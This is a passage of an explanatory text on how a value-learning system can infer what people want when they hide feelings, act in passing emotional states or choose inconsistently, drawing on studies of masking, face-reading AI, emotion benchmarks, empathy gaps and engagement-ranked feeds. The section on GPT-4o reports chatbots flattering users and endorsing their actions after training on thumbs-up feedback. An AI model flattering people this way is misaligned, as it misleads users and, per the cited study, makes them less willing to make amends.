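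**Masking** means showing a different emotion from the one felt, such as smiling to disguise sadness or acting modestly when very proud. The proud person may badly want recognition, but her modesty suggests that she could do without it. Masking is usually worse for a learner than suppression, because a blank face gives it little information, while a false smile leads it to the wrong conclusion.

**Display rules** are social norms about which emotions to show, to whom and when. A shop assistant has to be pleasant to a rude customer even when she wants him to leave. Sociologists call this part of a job emotional labour. Because display rules lead people in the same role to hide the same emotions, observing more shop assistants will not correct for the concealment.

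These rules also vary from place to place. *Regulation of positive and negative emotion* (Snyder, Heller and colleagues, 2013) cites research showing that people in Eastern cultures tend to suppress their emotions more than people in Western ones, and that American students reported more suppression in their first term of college than in their last term of high school. The paper's own surveys collected more than 16,000 responses over four years at Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert that encourages "radical self expression". Participants said they hid their feelings less at the festival than at home, mainly because they hid positive feelings less. A learner that got to know them at the festival would therefore underestimate how much they enjoyed things at home.

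Hiding a feeling does not necessarily get rid of it. In the experiments that Snyder and colleagues review, people who hid a negative emotion still felt it almost or just as strongly, and their hearts showed more signs of stress. People who hid a positive emotion felt less of it. So someone who hides their hurt at an insult probably still wants an apology.

A **secondary emotion** is a feeling that arises in reaction to another feeling. Suppose the flatmate forgets the woman's birthday. Her hurt turns into anger, and that evening she shouts at him about the washing-up. A learner would infer that she wants a cleaner kitchen, when she wants him to care about her. This differs from masking because she really is angry, and she may not realise that she is hurt. If the learner asks her what is wrong, she may sincerely answer that it's the washing-up.

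### How politeness changes the calculation

A simple calculation shows how much concealment can matter. A manager gives a colleague a new task, and she smiles. Before seeing the smile, a learner thinks it equally likely that she is pleased or displeased. It assumes that pleased people smile at a new task 80% of the time and displeased people 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(pleased | smile) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

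But suppose politeness makes displeased people in this office smile 70% of the time. Replacing 0.1 with 0.7 gives a probability of 0.53, so the smile gives the learner almost no information. If displeased people smiled 80% of the time, it would give none.

The gap grows with more evidence. With each smile, the odds that she is pleased grow by a factor equal to the ratio of the two smiling rates. The learner that ignores politeness uses a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so after ten independent smiles its odds are 8^10, or about a billion to one. The correct ratio is 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14, which gives odds of about 3.8 to 1 after ten smiles. The Boltzmann learner made the same kind of mistake about the cake.

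Even 3.8 to 1 may be too high, because it was calculated as if each smile were independent evidence. If the colleague either always smiles at requests or never does, her smiles after the first add no evidence, and the odds stay at 1.14 to 1.

A learner can avoid the worst of this without knowing the true rate. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to displeased people in this office smiling 10% of the time, and a 1% probability to their smiling 70% of the time. After ten independent smiles, its odds that she is pleased are about 380 to 1. Those odds are still far too high, but they are much lower than a billion to one, because a displeased person is far more likely to smile ten times in a row if the office is a polite one. A designer can therefore greatly reduce the error by including the possibility of politeness, even with a poor guess at how common it is.

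### How well people see through it

Faces are an unreliable guide to emotion even when nobody is hiding anything. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But how they express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can go with several emotions or with none. A scowl may only mean that someone is concentrating. LaPalme, Barsade and colleagues (2023), in *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, cite evidence that fewer than a third of people typically sweat, tremble or scream when afraid.

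Deliberate concealment makes emotions harder to infer. LaPalme and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers correctly identified a deceptive facial expression only about 59% of the time. In early work on naming the hidden emotion, people succeeded less than 20% of the time, even with close friends. The second figure matters more for a learner trying to infer desires. A learner that knows a colleague's smile is false still doesn't know whether she is angry about the task, afraid of failing at it or sad about something at home, and each of these would call for a different response.

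For their own test, LaPalme and colleagues asked 16 actors to remember occasions when they had felt one emotion and shown another, and filmed them reliving these for a few seconds at a time. This produced 97 clips of four kinds: anger shown as contentment, contentment shown as anger, sadness shown as joy, and joy shown as sadness. More than 3,700 American adults each watched four of the clips. For each clip, they chose from 18 options the emotion the actor was trying to express, and then the one the actor was trying to hide. An answer counted as correct only if both choices were right.

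The average score was 0.54, barely above chance, on an index where guessing scores 0.50 however many options there are. This does not mean that 54% of answers were correct. Scores varied widely from clip to clip. Sadness behind joy scored 0.83, but anger behind contentment scored 0.23, well below chance. Anger behind contentment is also the combination a manager would most need to notice in a colleague who smiles at an unwelcome task.

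LaPalme and colleagues conclude that people can detect deliberately concealed emotions. Their average result supports this only weakly, and the test made detection easier than it usually is. Viewers knew from the questions that the actor was hiding something. The researchers chose pairs of opposite emotions partly because earlier work suggested that more of the hidden feeling shows when the two conflict. Viewers also rated the clips near the bottom of a five-point scale for believability, so the acting may have revealed much of the hidden emotion. On the other hand, viewers watched strangers for a few seconds without knowing what had happened to them, and a friend who knew might do better.

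The same study shows that ordinary politeness can cover a feeling even when the speaker isn't trying to hide it. When actors expressed anger without words, viewers recognised it easily, with an index of 0.93. When they said "Hello. How are you?" while feeling angry, the index fell to 0.59, and viewers chose "neutral" more often than "anger".

LaPalme and colleagues report that training people to spot micro-expressions has not made them better at detecting lies. Micro-expressions are involuntary facial movements that last a fraction of a second, and some people hope they will reveal what someone is hiding. LaPalme and colleagues also cite evidence that people are less accurate at reading faces from other racial groups, and that teachers tend to see Black children as angrier than white children. A machine that learned to read faces from human judgements could pick up the same bias and then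 misjudge what those children want.

### Teaching a machine to read reactions

People scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and roll their eyes at automatic doors without meaning to teach them anything. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) investigated whether a machine could learn a task from such reactions, which require no extra effort from people.

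To train such a system, the researchers had to know what their observers wanted, so they tied the observers' pay to the score of a simulated bus. Seventeen people watched the bus drive around a grid. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. It followed a fixed route that included many mistakes. The researchers filmed the observers' faces, telling them only that the recordings were for research.

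The six authors first tried to interpret the reactions themselves. Each watched a video of every observer, shown beside a version of the game that disguised the objects, and then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This was not statistically significantly better than chance. One author did significantly better, with 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, while another scored below zero. The faces did contain usable information, but most of the authors could not reliably extract it.

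A neural network then learned to predict the points from the observers' facial and head movements. The researchers tested it in three ways:

- **Familiar people, same task.** On recordings held back from training, the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024).
- **New people, same task.** Ten new observers watched the bus live while it adjusted its driving to their faces. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a bus driving at random. In seven, it ended up favouring a reward ranking that led to the best possible driving.
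- **Familiar people, new task.** Fourteen of the original observers also watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling. An adapted version of the network ranked eight of the robot's attempts from their pooled reactions, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one.

These results show that a machine can learn something from faces alone about what people want. But Cui and colleagues describe the live test as preliminary, and driving at random is an easy standard to beat.

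The experiment also removed most of the reasons people have for hiding their feelings. The observers sat in an isolated room with one thing to watch, and nobody would be offended if they grimaced at a crash. In everyday life, people are usually attending to their own tasks, so a machine would first have to work out whether a frown had anything to do with the machine itself. People may also react late or in anticipation, which makes it hard to match a reaction to an event. Even a clear smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

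The network could learn what the observers' faces meant because the payments let the researchers know what the observers wanted. The known rewards served the same purpose in Shah and colleagues' experiment. To use the network on someone else, a designer has to assume that person's face shows what they want in the same way. If the observers made little effort to hide their disappointment, the network will have learned roughly the 10% smiling rate in the example above, and will apply it in an office where the true rate is 70%.

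People may also put on expressions once they know that a system is adapting to their faces. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately change her reactions to manipulate a robot, which might be harmful if the robot worked among other people, such as in a busy hospital.

### Hidden emotion in text

Chatbots mostly work from words, and people hide their feelings in words too. Someone who writes "great, thanks" after a useless answer may be delighted, polite or sarcastic. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced FACET, a test that covers cases like this. It has 480 items in both Chinese and English. Of these, 60 ask a model to recognise an openly expressed emotion, and another 60 ask about an emotion hidden behind sarcasm, politeness or passive aggression. The model chooses from the same list of 62 emotions for both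 kinds.

In one hidden-emotion item, Mary discovers that her husband is secretly deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. He claims he was only clearing his phone's memory. She replies that he and his ex seem to be chatting happily and asks whether he would like her to leave them to it. According to the psychologists who checked the answers, she is dissatisfied or angry, although her words taken literally are a considerate offer.

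Lv and colleagues tested nine models, and all nine did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones in both languages.

| Model | Open, Chinese (%) | Hidden, Chinese (%) | Open, English (%) | Hidden, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.0 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 33.3 |
| Grok 4 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 30.6 |
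| DeepSeek R1 | 61.5 | 51.1 | 46.9 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.3 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 23.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.6 | 39.2 | 43.3 | 24.2 |
| GLM 4.5 | 48.6 | 35.6 | 47.5 | 24.7 |

The average score fell from about 60% to 47% in Chinese and from 51% to 29% in English. With only 60 items of each kind, a single score has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. GPT-5's 9-point fall in Chinese could therefore be due to chance, but its 28-point fall in English is too large for that.

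An answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' label exactly, and the list includes anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment, aversion and dissatisfaction as separate emotions. A model that called Mary resentful would have understood her fairly well and still been marked wrong, so the low scores do not mean that the models misunderstood two-thirds of the English conversations. Open emotions were scored the same way, so exact matching does not by itself explain the drop, though the right label may be more debatable when a speaker is hiding something.

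The gap between the languages is also hard to interpret. Lv and colleagues selected the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese, and although they checked the translations, an indirect remark may lose some of its force in English. The main results compare the models only with one another, so they do not show whether people would do better. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may perform better.

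Lv and colleagues found that models often misclassified restrained resistance as hurt. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without saying what is wrong with it, and she asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models' answer was that she felt aggrieved, but the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. A system that made this mistake might comfort someone who wanted her critic to be specific or to stop.

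A system can also recognise an emotion but misjudge what the person wants. In another part of the test, a woman writes that she prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband came home late without a present. She smiled through the meal although she was hurt. He had recently remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to communicate with him. Doubao recognised that she was hurt because he could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers. Of the nine models, Doubao ranked first for empathetic understanding in Chinese and GPT-5 ranked last, although GPT-5 was better at naming emotions. The judge was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers had checked against psychologists' ratings. If its ratings are right, the woman wanted someone to understand why she was hurt, and GPT-5 treated her message as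 a request for advice.

### When context restores the signal

The woman hid her feelings from her husband but described them to a chatbot. This suggests that one way around concealment is to look for situations where the person has less reason to hide. Suppose the smiling colleague is polite in front of her manager, but when she opens the task alone at her desk she smiles only if she means it, so the 10% rate applies. One private smile then makes the odds that she is pleased 8 times as high, while ten public smiles make them only 3.8 times as high.

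Her later behaviour can help too. Suppose that pleased people try to swap a task with someone else 10% of the time, and displeased people 60% of the time. If the colleague smiles ten times and then tries to swap, the odds that she is pleased fall by a factor of 6, from 3.8 to 1 to about 0.63 to 1. The learner should now think she is probably displeased. This conclusion is only as good as the assumed rates, and she might be swapping because she has a holiday booked.

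A learner could also try to correct for how much a particular person hides, but evidence from Eldesouky and colleagues suggests that this would be difficult. They asked 508 people in couples how much they used eight ways of managing their emotions, including suppression and masking. How much people used a method on negative feelings was only weakly related to how much they used it on positive ones (average correlation 0.14). In a smaller group, what people said they did in general was also only weakly related to what they reported doing in one particular week (average correlation 0.24). The study measured each habit with a single question, which tends to lower such correlations. Still, a learner that knew the colleague hides her irritation could not assume that she also hides her pleasure, or that she would hide either next week.

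Knowing the situation is more promising than knowing the person's habits, because display rules apply to everyone in the situation. A learner that knows the manager decides on promotions can expect everyone to smile more, and so give each smile less weight. But a learner may still fail to use the context it has. The FACET items about hidden emotion included the conversation leading up to the remark, and the models still did much worse on them.

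Context helps less with secondary emotions. The tests by LaPalme and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both concern feelings that someone is hiding, so they give little indication of how well people or machines recognise hurt beneath sincere anger. The woman who shouts about the washing-up will also shout in private, so a learner that watches her at home will only see more anger. To recognise the hurt, it would have to know about the forgotten birthday and notice that dirty dishes had never bothered her before.

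Detecting hidden emotions also carries risks. Cui and colleagues point out that a company could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent and use them to make its messages more persuasive. Even a system designed to help people could do harm, because people usually hide a feeling for a reason. Snyder and colleagues note that concealing a negative emotion can spare someone unwanted questions or concern. The smiling colleague may dislike the task but still prefer doing it to seeming difficult. If a system reported her displeasure to her manager, it would be acting on her wish to avoid the task at the expense of her wish not to seem difficult.

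## Choices made under a passing emotional state

The lonely woman who buys cake poses a different problem from the colleague who smiles at an unwelcome task. Even if she hid nothing, her loneliness would still affect which of her desires she acted on. Every evening she may want both to eat cake and to stay healthy, but buy the cake only when she is lonely.

### The hot–cold empathy gap

The behavioural economist George Loewenstein studied what he called visceral states, such as hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue. These can change what a person wants within minutes, yet he argued that people find it very hard to imagine being in a different state. He and his colleagues called this an empathy gap, because it resembles the difficulty of imagining what someone else feels. A person in a "cold" (calm) state underestimates how much a "hot" (aroused) state will change what she wants. For example,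 someone who has just eaten a huge dinner may say she will skip breakfast, then eat it as usual in the morning.

In one experiment, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it and become curious about the answers.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested whether the gap also runs from hot to cold, as when a hungry shopper buys food she won't want after supper. They offered employees at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to arrive in a week. Employees chose between fruit (apples or bananas) and less healthy snacks (crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars or Snickers). The researchers asked some people just after lunch, when most people are full, and others late in the afternoon, when most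 are hungry, and told each person at which of these times the snack would come. A week later they returned at that time and let everyone take any snack they liked, without mentioning the earlier choice.

The study had 200 participants, 50 for each combination of times. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts of how many people chose each kind of snack and how many changed their minds.

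| State when choosing in advance | State when the snack arrived | Unhealthy choice in advance | Unhealthy choice on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 54% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

When people chose next week's snack in advance, they allowed for how hungry they expected to be. Those expecting to be hungry chose an unhealthy snack 31 percentage points more often than those expecting to be full. But their hunger at the time of choosing also made a difference of 21 points, even though it would have no bearing on next week's snack. The gap was about the same size in both directions.

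When the snacks arrived, the share of people choosing an unhealthy one rose from about half to 83%. Of the 99 people who had first picked fruit, 70 changed their minds, compared with 5 of the 101 who had picked something else. The shift also occurred in people who were in the same state both times, so Read and van Leeuwen do not attribute it to the empathy gap. They compare these participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Economists often explain such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards.

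The reversal would badly mislead a learner that used the Boltzmann model. Suppose it treats the 50 people who were full both times as a single chooser. The people, the snacks and the time of day were the same for both sets of choices, and only the delay differed. From the advance choices, the learner would infer a preference for fruit of ln(37/13) ≈ 1.05. From the choices on the spot, it would infer a preference for the unhealthy snacks of ln(35/15) ≈ 0.85, the same figure as for the cake buyer.

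Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger instead of measuring it. Some people may also have picked fruit in advance to look sensible in front of a stranger. Hunger isn't an emotion, so the result applies to loneliness or anger only if they affect choices in a similar way. The quiz experiment gives some support for that similarity, since curiosity is closer to an emotion.

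Not every effect of a passing state is an error. A chocolate bar is worth more to a hungry person, so choosing it more often when hungry can be sensible. Buying too much food for next week while hungry reflects a mistaken prediction. Planning to eat fruit and then taking chocolate may be weakness of will or a change of mind. A learner that corrected for all effects of hunger would offer hungry people too little to eat.

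### Wanting, liking and approving

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the craving that makes someone seek a thing out, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two depend on different processes in the brain. According to *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), an intervention can suppress either one without affecting the other. Some addicts, for instance, crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

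Experiments on rats also show that wanting can change before an animal has any new experience of liking. Rats normally dislike very salty food and avoid it. When researchers deprived them of salt, the rats began to seek out salty food before they had tasted it in that state, so they could not yet have discovered that they now liked it. The interventions are stronger evidence that wanting and liking are separate, because in these experiments both changed in the same direction.

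Inverse reinforcement learning mostly detects wanting, because wanting leads to action. The purchases of someone who craves cake on lonely evenings but barely enjoys it will look the same as those of someone who savours every bite.

One proposal is for AI systems to infer wanting, liking and approving separately. Approving means judging that something fits one's goals or the kind of person one hopes to be. The system would estimate wanting from choices, liking from facial expressions or questionnaires, and approving from people's ratings of outcomes. It would then put the three on a common scale and combine them.

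The result depends heavily on how it combines them. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that the woman's evenings look like this:

| | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 70 | 90 | 10 |
| Fruit | 50 | 40 | 70 |

A simple average favours cake, by 57 to 53. Another rule adds up the squared distance of each score from 100 and picks the option with the lowest total. Under this rule fruit wins, with 7,000 to cake's 9,100, because squaring heavily penalises cake's very low score for approval. Nothing in the scores indicates which rule is right.

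Each measure also has its own problems. People hide their feelings and say what sounds respectable, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to their choices. But collecting all three measures would at least let a learner detect when they disagree. A system that recorded the woman buying cake every evening, looking miserable as she ate it and rating it a bad idea would have good reason to ask her before ordering more.

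### Emotion as part of the value

Sotala gives emotion a more central role, proposing that feelings are one way the brain records what a person values. If so, a learner that filtered out feelings would lose much of what it was trying to learn.

Sotala's argument starts from the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent receives now, and the value of a situation, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on. This technical sense of "value" is narrower than the sense in which a value is something a person endorses after thought. Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group situations with similar prospects of reward. These concepts acquire affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that reflects those prospects, and people come to value them for their own sake. On this account, a woman who has often been happy at her grandmother's table may come to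 value family meals even when the food is bad.

Affect changes with circumstances, as it should if it encodes value in this way. A person alone outside at night starts to see the surroundings as safe or dangerous, and may find a familiar route unpleasant. Affect also spreads from one situation to those that lead to it. Someone afraid of snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest one. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates its estimates similarly, by passing the value of a situation back to the situations that precede it.

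Sotala proposes that an AI system learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and use that map to rank possible outcomes. He gives more weight to liking than to wanting, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

A test for young children called Less Is More illustrates the trouble with relying on choices alone. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the treats on the tray she does not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. A learner that took their choices at face value would conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

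Sotala acknowledges that his account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire not to want the drug. This gap is serious because the cake buyer may be acting against such a desire. The fear of zoos is another difficulty, because it fits his description of how affect encodes value, yet the person who has it might be glad to lose it.

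### How more engagement can mean less benefit

Social media platforms learn from momentary choices on a huge scale. They record what people click on and how long they stay, then show them more of whatever keeps them there. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that his guests have emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, even though some of them may have been hoping he would take it away.

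The model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who look at a series of posts or videos. While the reflective self is interested, each item gives it an average benefit of v. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user gains nothing more but may not be able to stop. This is because, after each item, the impulsive self continues to the next one with probability p regardless.

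A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. The second lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, each with a loss of W. Adding them together gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform and both numbers are zero.

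Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the platform makes its content steadily more "moreish", which raises p:

| Chance that the impulsive self carries on (p) | Average items viewed | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

In the platform's data, sessions get longer and longer until the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero benefit.

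Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If p stays at zero and the platform raises q to about 0.93 by making its content interesting for longer, the user again views 14 items on average but gains 7 instead of 1. Even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could not tell from session length alone which of these had happened.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, either. Suppose content that appeals to the impulsive self is also somewhat better for the reflective self, so that v rises from 1.5 towards 2 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when p is about 0.55, and then falls. A platform that removed everything moreish would leave this user worse off.

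The model assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit at all and correctly estimates its average benefit from doing so. Under this assumption, a user may regret a particular session, but visiting cannot leave the reflective self worse off on average. This seems too optimistic, since many people open an app without deciding to, and the model may understate the harm to them. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones.

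### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, that tested whether the platform was giving people what they said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for two minutes.

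In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. Because the recent tweets came from accounts the users had chosen, the comparison helps separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of whom people follow.

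The table gives the main differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings of the recent tweets varied. A positive number means the rating was higher for the tweets the algorithm selected.

| Participants' rating | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
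| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Their behaviour overall therefore seemed to show that they wanted more of what it selected, yet people said they wanted less of the political tweets it chose. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit is evidence of a conflict between behaviour and stated preference only for political tweets. It also does not prove that anger kept people on the platform, since the researchers did not vary the anger in a tweet and observe how people responded.

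The researchers also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, which was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's stated preferences may therefore also reinforce their prejudices. Milli and colleagues caution that the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and that half of these came from the engagement algorithm.

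Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they measured reactions to single tweets. They cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

### Thumbs-up for flattery

Chatbot developers can make a similar mistake by training on users' immediate reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily, and the company withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

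In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But the company believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

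An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on the thumbs data, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer adds the thumbs score with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.05. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4. Training would push the model towards flattery, even though the individual scores had not changed.

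According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well in trials. Those trials relied partly on the same kind of quick reaction as the training, so they were poorly suited to revealing its faults. OpenAI has since said that it will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its explanation of what went wrong is an early self-assessment, and because the company made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

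Experiments offer more direct evidence that people reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

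People who talked to the flattering version came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated the flattering bot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again, according to an earlier version of the paper that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title.

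The 2026 version adds an experiment in which people read a flattering or a critical reply and were told it came from either an AI system or another person. The supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

The live experiment does not show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice, because the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat participants' behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Many people would rate such a bot poorly even if they welcomed honest criticism. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so the bot's criticism may sometimes have been wrong. They measured people's intentions straight after the chat, so it is unclear whether anyone later apologised less or regretted the advice.

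### When the hot choice may be the truer one

The snack experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems that a learner should trust what people decide when they are calm. Among people choosing a snack for an afternoon when they would be hungry, 54% of those who had just eaten chose an unhealthy one, compared with 78% of those who were hungry when they chose. People misjudged what they would want in the other state about as much when they were calm as when they were hungry. Read and van Leeuwen didn't ask anyone whether they regretted their snack, so the results do not show whether the planned apple or the eventual Mars bar was closer to what people valued.

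Fear can make people better informed. A woman may feel afraid on a familiar street at night and take the long way home. If people do get attacked there after dark, her fear drew her attention to a danger she overlooks in daylight, even if she thinks herself silly the next morning. Someone who avoids zoos for fear of snakes is just as frightened, but the snakes are behind glass and pose little danger. A learner can tell these cases apart by checking how dangerous each place is, which matters much more than how calm the person was.

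Grief is a harder case because it can rest on a correct judgement. On the appraisal theory that Sotala draws on, sadness can come from judging that something valuable has gone for good, as a widower rightly does. His grief may be the best evidence a learner will ever get of how much he valued his marriage, so the learner should not filter it out as a passing disturbance. But grief can still be a poor guide to what he should do next. If he decides in the first month to sell the house they shared, he may be misjudging what he will want in two years. The learner could treat his grief as evidence of what he values and still ask whether he would like to wait before selling.

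With love, it is hard even to say whether the emotional state or the calm one distorts a person's judgment. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that marriages sometimes fail because people who decide to marry in a hot state cannot anticipate life after their feelings cool. But a calm person may be just as bad at imagining what it is like to be in love. People endorse some choices in both states. A father who gives up a promotion to look after his sick daughter acts out of love, and he may endorse the decision just as firmly years later. That lasting endorsement would give a learner good reason to trust the choice.

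People would reverse other choices once the emotion had passed. For example, a woman in love may accept a marriage proposal that she would turn down six months later. By then she may see her partner more clearly, or she may have lost the feeling that made the marriage worth wanting. Her behaviour fits both explanations, and a learner could act on one of them only if someone had already decided whether her earlier or later judgement should take priority.

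## Inconsistent choices and preferences made up on the spot

A passing mood explains some of the cake buyer's contradictory choices, but people also contradict themselves when their mood stays the same. Someone asked the same question twice in one calm afternoon may give two different answers.

One kind of contradiction is a failure of transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefer x to z. A woman who prefers apple cake to berry cake, berry cake to carrot cake, and carrot cake to apple cake has intransitive preferences. They form a cycle, so whichever cake she has, she would prefer one of the others.

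A framing effect occurs when a change of wording alters someone's choice even though the information stays the same. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the ratings used to train chatbots, cites the standard example: people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate".

People's preference between two options can reverse depending on how they are asked. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) explains that people in gambling experiments quite often choose the gamble they value less highly. Suppose a man picks a safe gamble, with a 90% chance of £4, over a long shot, with a 10% chance of £40, but says the safe gamble is worth £3 to him and the long shot £5. If both answers express his preferences, they form a cycle. He prefers the safe gamble to the long shot, values the long shot the same as £5, prefers £5 to £3, and values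 £3 the same as the safe gamble. Alternatively, choosing and pricing may bring out different rankings. Chatbot developers collect both comparisons and numerical scores, so they could learn different rewards from the same person.

### What a cycle does to a learner

Suppose the woman compares the three cakes in pairs many times. She picks apple over berry 60% of the time, berry over carrot 60% of the time, and carrot over apple 60% of the time. A learner using the Boltzmann model with β set to 1 turns each 60% into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Apple's reward must be 0.41 higher than berry's, and berry's 0.41 higher than carrot's, which puts apple 0.81 above carrot. But the third comparison requires carrot to be 0.41 above apple, so no set of rewards can fit all three comparisons.

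The learner picks the scores that make the observed choices most likely. In this model, the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each cake won 60% of its comparisons with another and 40% with the third, so if she compared each pair equally often, each cake won half its comparisons overall. Only equal scores predict this, so the learner gives all three cakes the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

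Each prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points, and more data will not reduce the error. The woman leans one way in every comparison, but the learner assigns her the same scores it would assign to someone who was indifferent.

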